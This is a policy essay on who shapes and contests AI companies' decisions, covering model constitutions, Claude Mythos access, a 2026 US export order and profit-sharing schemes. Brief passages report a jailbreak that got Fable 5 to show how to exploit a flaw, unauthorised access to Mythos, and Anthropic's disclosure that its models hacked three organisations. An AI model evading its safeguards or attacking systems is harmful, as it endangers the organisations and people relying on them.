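In January 2026 Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution for Claude. Anthropic's staff wrote it with comments from outside experts, and the company invited further criticism. The University of Oxford (2026) published a comment regretting that the new document drops the 2023 version's reference to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and does not clearly include rights such as freedom of religion.

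Suzanne Nossel, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, makes a more basic complaint in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. She says Anthropic's constitution tells Claude how to behave but gives its users no rights, appeals or outside review. She wants users and other people the model affects to be able to contest harmful answers, unexplained refusals and patterns of error. The 2023 experiment also gave people nowhere to complain if a model answered badly, although it let them suggest how it should answer.

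OpenAI has continued to consult the public about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The rankings differed most on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

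Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. One of their worries was that looser rules might allow large-scale political manipulation. This concern is reasonable, and participants who judged one answer at a time had little reason to think about it. But OpenAI did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant, or invite them to respond to its objections.

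According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), public feedback has led to many changes to the Model Spec, and anyone at the company can propose one. OpenAI keeps the final decision, with staff from across the company approving the final text.

### Who sets the agenda

In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue that companies that consult the public usually decide what the public may discuss and whether to act on the result. They think people also need independent ways to challenge a company, and that these depend on conditions such as being able to organise.

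The public constitution shows how a company can narrow the agenda without obvious bad faith. One participant proposed restricting AI use by people with a criminal record. The organisers removed the statement during moderation, and acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with such decisions. Many people would welcome its removal, but this also took a question about who should have access to the model off the agenda. In its study, OpenAI chose the prompts before anyone took part.

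Critics call consultation "participation-washing" when a company uses it mainly to make its plans look legitimate. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, point out that people asked to help design an AI system can seldom stop its development. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects that public participation is expensive and may lead to worse decisions. Maas and Moreno Inglés agree that it is expensive but think it is worthwhile, because people can no longer opt out of AI in medicine, finance and the courts.

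Meta's Board has more power than these consultations, since it can make the company restore a post. But it could not stop Meta in January 2025 from ending its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosening its rules on subjects such as immigration. That April, the Board criticised Meta for making the changes "hastily". The Board also recommended that Meta publish data on how accurately it enforces its rules against violence and incitement, but Meta has not done so.

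Nossel accepts that the Board's powers are limited, but argues that it makes Meta explain difficult choices in public. She is defending an institution she belongs to, but the Board's review of Meta's cross-check programme supports her. Under the programme, Meta gave posts by prominent users extra checks before any removal, so harmful posts could stay up for weeks or even months. The Board got Meta to disclose how the programme worked and made 32 recommendations. Meta admitted that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape penalties. It then cut the time it took to deal with most of these posts by 96 per cent.

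However, the Board began that review only after a whistleblower had revealed the programme. An appeals body can demand reasons for the practices it knows about, but it may need outsiders to discover the rest. Abiri also argues that fair appeals can make Meta's removals more acceptable without showing why a private company should have so much power over public speech.

### No say over a model's release

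The Board's binding powers cover posts and, more recently, some decisions about accounts. It plans to look more closely at chatbots and AI agents, and argues that companies should consult independent bodies while they are still designing products. It can neither stop Meta from releasing an AI model nor set conditions on the release.

The public constitution could not have done so either, because its principles only covered which of two answers a model should prefer. The organisers rejected the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the constitution could not give the model that ability. A demand that Anthropic delay a release until outsiders had tested the model would have been even harder to express as such a preference.

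OpenAI deals with the risks of its most capable models in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. A member of the public who persuades the company to change the Model Spec can therefore affect how a released model behaves, but has no say in whether OpenAI releases it.

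## Claude Mythos: who was given access, and who could object

In April 2026 Anthropic kept a new frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations. Neither Meta's Oversight Board nor the public constitution could influence this kind of decision. Anthropic decided both whether to release the model and who could use it, and this affected banks, governments and computer users who had no contract with the company. In June the US government issued an order, and for two weeks none of Anthropic's customers could use its two newest models.

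### The first 50 organisations

Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Attackers could use such a model to break into computers, but defenders could use it to find and repair the flaws first.

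Anthropic gave two reasons for not releasing Claude Mythos to everyone. The company had not yet developed safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses, and it expected similar models to spread soon. It therefore wanted organisations that look after important software to have a head start.

Anthropic gave eleven launch partners access to Claude Mythos: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 organisations that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure", but didn't name them. It offered the whole group up to $100 million of free use.

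These are good reasons for holding the model back, but they don't explain why Anthropic chose these 50 organisations. Many others maintain software that hospitals, banks and power companies depend on. Anthropic didn't publish an order of priority, which the American kidney network does, or a date for admitting more organisations. Maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can use and change, could apply through an existing scheme, but Anthropic announced no such route for banks or hospitals. JPMorganChase was the only bank on the published list. Other banks couldn't tell whether Anthropic had rejected them or never considered them.

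Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It also suggested that an independent body, bringing together companies and governments, might eventually take over large security projects like this one.

### People and firms without access

Suppose Inês uses Firefox and keeps her savings at a small bank in Porto. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in Firefox after a single round of testing with Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*. That makes Inês safer, although neither she nor her bank has ever used Mythos. But the bank runs payment software that nobody else uses, so no Glasswing partner has much reason to check it. If criminals get a similar model before the bank does, her savings are at greater risk. Restricting access also protects her, because it makes the model harder for those criminals to get.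 She would therefore want her bank to have access to Mythos, but would not want it released to everyone.

Larger banks had the same problem. Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, found that German banks were well aware of the threat from Mythos but couldn't "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying", according to Canepa's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026). He worried that companies without the technology might come to depend on the state for help. The Bundesbank's president, Joachim Nagel, was concerned about competition and argued that "all relevant institutions should have access", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). An American bank that can fix its systems months before its European rivals has an advantage over them, even if nobody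 intended it.

Regulators had to judge whether banks were ready for a threat that the regulators couldn't examine either. Smaller firms were probably in the worst position. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations privately lobbied Anthropic for access for two months, and a smaller firm, such as a savings bank in Porto, is unlikely to know whom to lobby.

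Experts disagree about how much the excluded organisations lost. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Hans de Vries, a former board member of the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, said companies were already repairing their systems with less sophisticated models. Other security experts thought fears of uncontrolled hacking were exaggerated. If these experts are right, the banks lost less by waiting for access, but Anthropic also had less reason to delay it.

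### What the objections achieved

On 16 April Anthropic's head for the UK and northern Europe said British banks would get the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). The banks were still waiting at the end of May.

The White House was part of the reason. According to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 29 April that the government opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to 120 companies. About 70 of these would have been new. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to an anonymous official and gives two grounds for it. One was misuse, a reasonable worry because a small group from a private online forum had got into the model without permission on the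 day Anthropic announced it. The other was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without making the model less useful to the government.

The second ground was awkward for the government because the National Security Agency was already using Mythos. The government was therefore influencing who else could have a scarce resource that it used itself. The Next Web's later article describes the second ground differently, as a lack of secure facilities and monitoring for so many users. The government had published no decision, so European banks had no official statement of reasons to respond to.

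European finance ministers discussed the problem in Brussels on 4 May, when no European government had access, and left without a solution. The European Commission's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, confirmed that Anthropic had briefed Commission officials on the model's abilities and risks, Banking Exchange reports. The company later agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for threats to the financial system, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). These briefings could help regulators understand the threat, but banks could not use them to check their own software.

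The European Parliament invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, warned that the Commission would obtain access if it needed to once its enforcement powers under the AI Act began in August. European officials' protests did lead to an offer from a competitor. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own security model, LaCasse reports.

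The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, demanded access "on equal terms". Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* reports that on 19 May the main political groups called for investment in European models instead. That investment might one day free Europe from such decisions about access, but it couldn't help a bank that needed to find its security flaws that summer.

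Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said on 29 May that Anthropic was willing to share Claude Mythos on a trial basis but that access had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". He couldn't explain why the process differed between companies (Milliken, 2026, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*). Bailey also headed the Financial Stability Board, so few people outside the United States were better placed to find out.

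Within days, Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the first EU body to receive such an offer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure. Then, on 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would give access to about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

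Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a clearer standard than the April announcement. A successful attack on each new partner's software could be catastrophic, and for most partners Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet security requirements. Choosing partners by the scale of potential harm is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible, but it favours large suppliers, much as LYFT favoured patients with many years to gain. A bank with two million customers would fall far short of 100 million, even if an attack would hurt those customers badly.

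It is unclear how much the European protests contributed to the widening of access. Bloomberg credits EU lobbying for the offer to ENISA, but the wider expansion followed weeks of work with the US government, and Anthropic had said in April that it wanted the project to grow. The White House's objection seems to have delayed access for the first 70 organisations by about five weeks. Anthropic then announced an expansion twice that size.

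### The export order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US and British governments and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received an order from the US government under export control rules, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The order barred every foreign national from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that it also covered foreigners living in the United States. The order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.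 A teacher in Ohio who planned her lessons with Fable 5 lost access to it because of a rule that didn't apply to her, though she could still use Anthropic's older models.

The government's letter contained no specific details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company inferred, partly from verbal evidence, that officials believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic told its customers this the same day and explained why it thought the order was a mistake. Customers therefore heard the government's reasons only from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted.

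Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that they could do the same. If so, switching off Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could have used a weaker model instead. But officials may not have had those comparisons on 12 June.

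Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Banks that waited through the spring for access to Mythos might have wanted a similar process from Anthropic.

The company then spent two weeks negotiating a settlement with the government. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers, who had no part in the negotiations.

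On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Fortune (2026). All of them were American organisations, so for several days a foreign company in the Glasswing project had no access while some American members did. DW reports that the government lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most powerful new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

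Customers had no part in this. Anthropic apologised to them and said it was working to restore access, but didn't point them to any way of challenging the order. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of people who use their AI systems. A small firm could therefore face new costs because of the order without ever having seen the reasons for it.

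Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the return of the models but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. He pointed out that the same office allowed sales of advanced AI chips to China in exchange for a share of the proceeds.

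### Europe after the order

In July the European Central Bank told banks to fix AI-related weaknesses in their security by 31 October (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). The same deadline applied to banks without Mythos and to the European units of JPMorganChase, which had been using the model since the launch.

A week later, the big British banks still had no date for getting Mythos. The few banks in Britain with access were mainly the local operations of American lenders, according to Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. Anthropic replied that it had begun supplying Mythos 5 outside the United States and was coordinating the rest of the supply with the US government. Bailey again called for international cooperation, while Harriet Rees, an adviser to the British government, wanted Britain to develop its own AI.

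A European Parliament committee finally questioned Anthropic on 14 July. It had asked for the company's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, as White reported in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. Greenberg answered questions about security and said Anthropic would keep working with the US government on a sustainable arrangement for customers and governments abroad. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, concluded that the company didn't care about Europe. The hearing put Anthropic's answers on the public record, but the committee couldn't order the company to change anything.

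ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after the offer. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute didn't get Mythos 5.1 either, although it had been among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original model. Access to one version evidently didn't entitle an institution to the next, so it might soon have to ask again.

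### The case for moving fast and telling few people

Patients and doctors argued about the kidney formula for ten years, but Anthropic expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards. If Anthropic had consulted everyone with an interest, the defenders' head start could have run out before the first bank received the model.

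Secrecy also protects people while developers fix flaws. Anyone who reads about a flaw before it is fixed can exploit it, so Anthropic described only flaws that developers had already fixed. Naming the other 40 organisations might have helped thieves choose whose accounts to steal. Each additional user also adds to the risk of a leak, as the break-in on the first day showed.

Even some people whose institutions were waiting for access saw merit in a slow start. Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said in April that everyone wanted access but that he thought it "right that access is limited for now", according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. His bank was not on the launch list, so he had little to gain by saying this. The Swiss financial regulator FINMA went further and warned that immediate broad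 access could endanger banks, because their security teams might not be able to handle everything the model found.

Later events support FINMA's concern. Within weeks, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic reported that checking and fixing them had become the slowest part of the work. If the people who fix flaws are already busy, doubling the number of organisations searching for them may not double the number of flaws fixed. This argument is weaker for organisations that have capable security teams and are still waiting for access, since a bank's own staff, for example, would fix its private payment software.

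Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic might be choosing a few outside testers of proven quality to reduce the risk of leaks. He noted that Britain's institute had a track record, while the EU's AI Office was unproven. This is a fair reason to start with the British institute, but choosing testers this way gives a new institution no chance to build a track record.

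The government can make a similar argument for its June order. If Fable 5 had really been helping people attack hospitals or power stations, a week's notice would have given them more time to do so, and others could have learned the jailbreak from a public description.

All this justifies acting before anyone can object and keeping technical details secret, but not refusing to hear objections afterwards. A court, for example, can freeze a suspect's bank account without warning and hear his side the following week. Anthropic could have told a bank in June that it had been too small to qualify without helping an attacker.

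### Anthropic's choice and the government's order

Anthropic did reasonably well on the first of the four questions. It publicly explained why it had held the model back, and by June it had published a standard for choosing partners. But it gave no reasons to the individual organisations it passed over. None of them had standing to challenge the choice, so they could only lobby, which was easier for a finance ministry than for a savings bank.

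Anthropic reviewed its own decisions, under pressure from the White House. An organisation still waiting in May couldn't know whether it had to persuade Anthropic or the White House. The remedy was later access, on terms settled by Anthropic and the US government, with no compensation for the months of waiting. Bloomberg notes that Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had hacked three organisations. This gives outsiders a reason to want someone else to check the company's precautions, though it doesn't show that Anthropic chose the wrong partners.

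The government's order did worse at giving reasons and letting affected people object. Anthropic had to infer the danger from conversations, and its customers had to rely on that inference. In practice, only Anthropic could argue for a change, and it had to make its case to the department that had imposed the restriction. It got a remedy within 18 days, whereas Uber's drivers waited six years for a ruling on their suspensions. But the remedy came through a private bargain, which left no published test for when the government may impose such a restriction again.

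The government has a better claim than Anthropic to make such decisions. Americans elect it, and Congress can change its powers, whereas nobody outside the company chose the people who drew up the Glasswing list. The government can therefore answer Abiri's question about the rightful basis of power more easily than Anthropic can, at least to Americans. But the order was aimed at foreign nationals, who can't vote in American elections.

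### The access rules now in force

Since 6 October, organisations have been able to apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newest version, which the company supplies only to security teams and life scientists it has vetted. This version's starting price is about two-thirds lower than Mythos Preview's April price, a difference that matters to small firms. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access for security work.

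| Level | Intended users | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers and independent researchers | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Teams that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

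Applicants have to prove who they are, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security measures. Inês's bank could apply for Defense Access and might hear back the same week. Since August, companies with an enterprise account have also been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 without using the model directly, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains. They receive only a list of flaws and suggested repairs. This gives a small firm much of what it needs, with far less risk that someone will misuse the model.

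Anthropic now also publishes grounds for refusal. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists the nature of an organisation's work, difficulty in confirming its identity, the risk that a government could force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. An applicant can respond to some of these with better evidence, but it can do little about the laws of the country where it operates.

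Existing Glasswing members, which Anthropic picked in the spring, move to the highest level without fresh approval for current models. New applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and that the middle level is not enough for their work. The US government helps review every new application at the highest level, so a company that tests a European power grid may depend on a foreign government's judgement to get a tool for protecting homes there.

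Applicants who fail can try again after seven days, and Anthropic suggests doing so if they have stronger evidence or their circumstances have changed. Anyone who qualifies for a lower level gets that in the meantime. Anthropic promises to email its decision but doesn't promise to explain it. If it rejects Inês's bank, the bank can reapply, but Anthropic will also judge the new application, and the rules don't provide for an appeal to anyone outside the company.

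## Sharing the gains: profit pledges, OpenAI's foundation and community agreements

Anthropic could give people like Inês some of the money it makes, instead of giving her bank an appeal. Researchers and AI companies have proposed several versions of this benefit-distribution approach. *Democratising AI*, by Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, distinguishes democratising AI profits, which means spreading the wealth that AI companies earn, from democratising AI governance, which means giving the people affected some influence over whether, how and by whom AI is used, developed and shared. A company could share its profits generously and still decide alone when to release a model.

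Seger and colleagues put governance first because they think a plan to share profits is acceptable only if the people it affects want it. For example, some might prefer a smaller payment and a later release, but a company that only sends them money won't learn that.

### A promise made before the profits exist

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which an AI company promises, long before it is enormously rich, to give away part of any enormous future profits. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, a report that OpenAI helped to fund, base the amount on the company's yearly profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They offer these rates as an illustration:

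| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its band, so a company always keeps more by earning more.

In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It gives away nothing from the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion and 20 per cent of the last $2.32 trillion:

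$0 + $24.12 billion + $464 billion = $488.12 billion

This is just under 10 per cent of the profit. If ten billion people shared it equally, each would get about $49 a year. If it went only to 500 million people who had lost their work to AI, each would get about $976, which would help a poor family but wouldn't replace a wage in a rich country.

A company might agree to this because the promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1 per cent chance of reaching such profits by 2060 and would then pay $488 billion a year for ever. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, those payments are worth $64.9 billion today, so the expected cost of the promise is about $649 million. By comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million, adjusted for inflation. The low expected cost also matters legally, because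 American courts judge directors by what a decision seemed likely to cost when they made it.

The same arithmetic makes it harder to persuade companies to sign the clause as AI improves. If the chance of a windfall rises to 10 per cent, the promise costs at least $6.5 billion, and the companies most likely to owe the money have the strongest reason not to sign. No major AI company had signed by the start of 2025, according to the Metaculus forecasting question *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020). Signing wouldn't have produced any money yet. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06 per cent of world output, below the first threshold, and OpenAI is still losing money.

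The company would choose the rates when it signed. The money would go to a separate body called a distributor, which could enforce the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues think everyone should have some say in how the distributor spends it, and suggest elections or a legal right to challenge its management. They also suggest giving companies some influence over the spending to persuade them to sign, which would leave everyone else with less influence. Even with the strongest of these rights, Inês could object only to how the distributor used the money, not to the release of the model that earned it.

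One historical precedent shows how little control the intended recipients may have. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, partly because it feared criticism and nationalisation. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to how large the profits were.

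### What the OpenAI Foundation received

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit business in 2019. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for those in the first round, and any returns above the caps were to go to the nonprofit. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The business became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received a 26 per cent stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It will also get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission*.

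Critics dispute whether this was a fair exchange. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to future profits in a company worth well over $500 billion, and that it also gave up much of its control. Those rights were hard to price because they paid out fully only if OpenAI succeeded enough for investors to reach their caps. Delaware's attorney general hired an independent financial adviser to examine the terms, but the people the nonprofit was supposed to benefit had no vote on them.

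OpenAI's foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which valued its shares and rights to further shares at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. This ratio is a little unfair, because the foundation had received its shares only two months before the year ended.

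Its giving has since grown quickly. In March 2026 the foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year on health research, jobs, AI safety and community programmes. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The $1 billion is far more than the $7.6 million the foundation gave away in 2024, but only 0.6 per cent of its assets.

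The larger promise is $25 billion for curing diseases and preparing society for the risks of AI. It has no deadline, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes. Most of the foundation's wealth is in shares, which it can't spend directly, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* explains. It could sell some of them without giving up control of the company, since its power to appoint directors comes from a separate class of shares. The foundation's own board decides how much to give and when, and neither attorney general set a minimum.

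### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could investigate because they supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review that lasted more than a year and ended with the nonprofit foundation still in control. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' earnings.

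The attorneys general also ensured that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even if the model passes the company's own risk tests. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. When the restructuring took effect, every other foundation director also sat on the company's board, and one of them had to leave that board within a year.

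This gives the foundation far more than a share of the profits, but it doesn't give the public a way to use the committee's power. Suppose a teacher has evidence that a forthcoming model will help pupils find ways to harm themselves. She can write to the committee, but the conditions don't require it to consider her evidence or tell her why it allowed the release.

She can't enforce the conditions in court either. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is an agreement between the attorney general and OpenAI, and disputes under it go to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to certain changes, such as a change in the company's mission or in who controls it. Releasing a model doesn't require this notice, though senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every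 quarter.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a duty that binds an institution from a right that an affected person can invoke. The paper finds a duty without such a right in North Carolina, which tells its agencies to notify people affected by AI but adds that nobody can enforce this. OpenAI's conditions are binding, but only an official can invoke them on the teacher's behalf. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Nearly all of them live outside Delaware and can't vote for or against her.

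### What outside groups asked for and what they got

A coalition called Eyes on OpenAI formed when the company was considering dropping nonprofit control. Keeping that control was a gain for OpenAI's critics, although the attorneys general negotiated it. The critics doubt that the foundation will use it. Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", referring to OpenAI's chief executive. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports. If a committee got a model changed in private, outsiders wouldn't see it, so critics can't tell whether the control is being used without records of what the committee asked for.

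A temporary commission that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta gave OpenAI non-binding advice to give its nonprofit much more money and to consult communities extensively about how AI affects them. The foundation has since given $50 million to community groups in two rounds and committed another $50 million for 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push* (2026) reports that in May the foundation added $250 million to study and soften AI's effects on workers. Community groups can apply for grants, but the foundation decides who receives them, and a group that objects to an OpenAI product may hesitate to say so while its application is pending.

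Attempts to reopen the deal have not succeeded. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued to restore its nonprofit structure, but in 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long to sue, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). The verdict therefore did not decide whether the restructuring had betrayed the charity's purpose.

The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, has used evidence from that trial to argue that OpenAI withheld important facts from California's attorney general. If so, this could matter a great deal, because he agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out nothing material to his review. But the group can only try to persuade him to act, much as a British liver patient has to persuade her doctors to bring an appeal.

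### Bargaining over a data centre

A company with an AI data centre sometimes needs something from the people who live nearby, such as planning permission. A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer makes promises to local people, for example about pollution, roads or jobs, usually in return for their support. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, recommends such agreements because residents often say that companies consult them but don't listen. Unlike a consultation, a contract can give residents promises they can enforce.

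A developer might offer a town of 5,000 households $10 million over ten years, or $200 per household each year. If the data centre's demand for power adds $15 a month to every electricity bill, each household pays $180 more a year and is only $20 better off. Residents need to know the effect on their bills before they sign. Yet IHRB reports that technology companies successfully lobbied for European rules that keep individual data centres' energy and water figures from nearby communities.

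Worrying about electricity bills is reasonable. Cravath reports that one new data centre in Utah will have a capacity of 9 gigawatts, more than twice the whole state's previous average use of 4 gigawatts.

Residents' bargaining power depends on whether anyone can still refuse the project. If the town council can reject it, the developer has a reason to improve the offer, but once the state has approved the site, the town can threaten little more than delay and bad publicity. IHRB warns that these agreements work much better for communities with the money and expertise to negotiate, which may not be the ones that most need protection.

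It also matters who signs the contract, because a residents' association that signs can sue if the developer breaks it. If only the council signs, a resident will usually have to persuade the council to act, and it may not want to sue one of its largest taxpayers. The developer may also ask the association to stop opposing the data centre in exchange for the benefits. Giving up that challenge might be a good bargain for residents, but only if they could have refused it.

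National politicians have made a broader deal on residents' behalf. In March 2026 seven American technology companies, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed a pledge at the White House to cover their data centres' energy costs. Whitford (2026), in *US AI companies sign White House ‘Ratepayer Protection Pledge’*, reports that President Trump presented the pledge as the answer to a public relations problem, because communities had become wary of data centres.

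If the companies keep this promise, it could save each household in the imaginary town $180 a year, almost as much as the local agreement would bring. But they made the promise to the president, and a resident whose bill rises has no contract of her own to enforce. Even a strong contract would give a town power only over the building and its effects, not over which models a company trains there or when it releases them.

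### Public funds and dividends

Governments could collect a share of AI profits for everyone by taxing the companies or owning part of them. Norway does something similar with its oil wealth, through a public investment fund that O'Keefe and colleagues valued at more than $1 trillion in 2020. OpenAI proposed a national public wealth fund in April 2026, along with taxes on robots, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI's Superintelligence Policy Blueprint*. By July it wanted the US government to take a 5 per cent stake in the company, according to *But U.S. AI policy is still a mess* (Kahn, 2026).

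OpenAI is seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian news report. At that price, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If a public fund held the stake and paid out 4 per cent of its value a year, each American would get about $7. The payment would become a meaningful income only if OpenAI grew enormously or the fund owned shares in many other companies.

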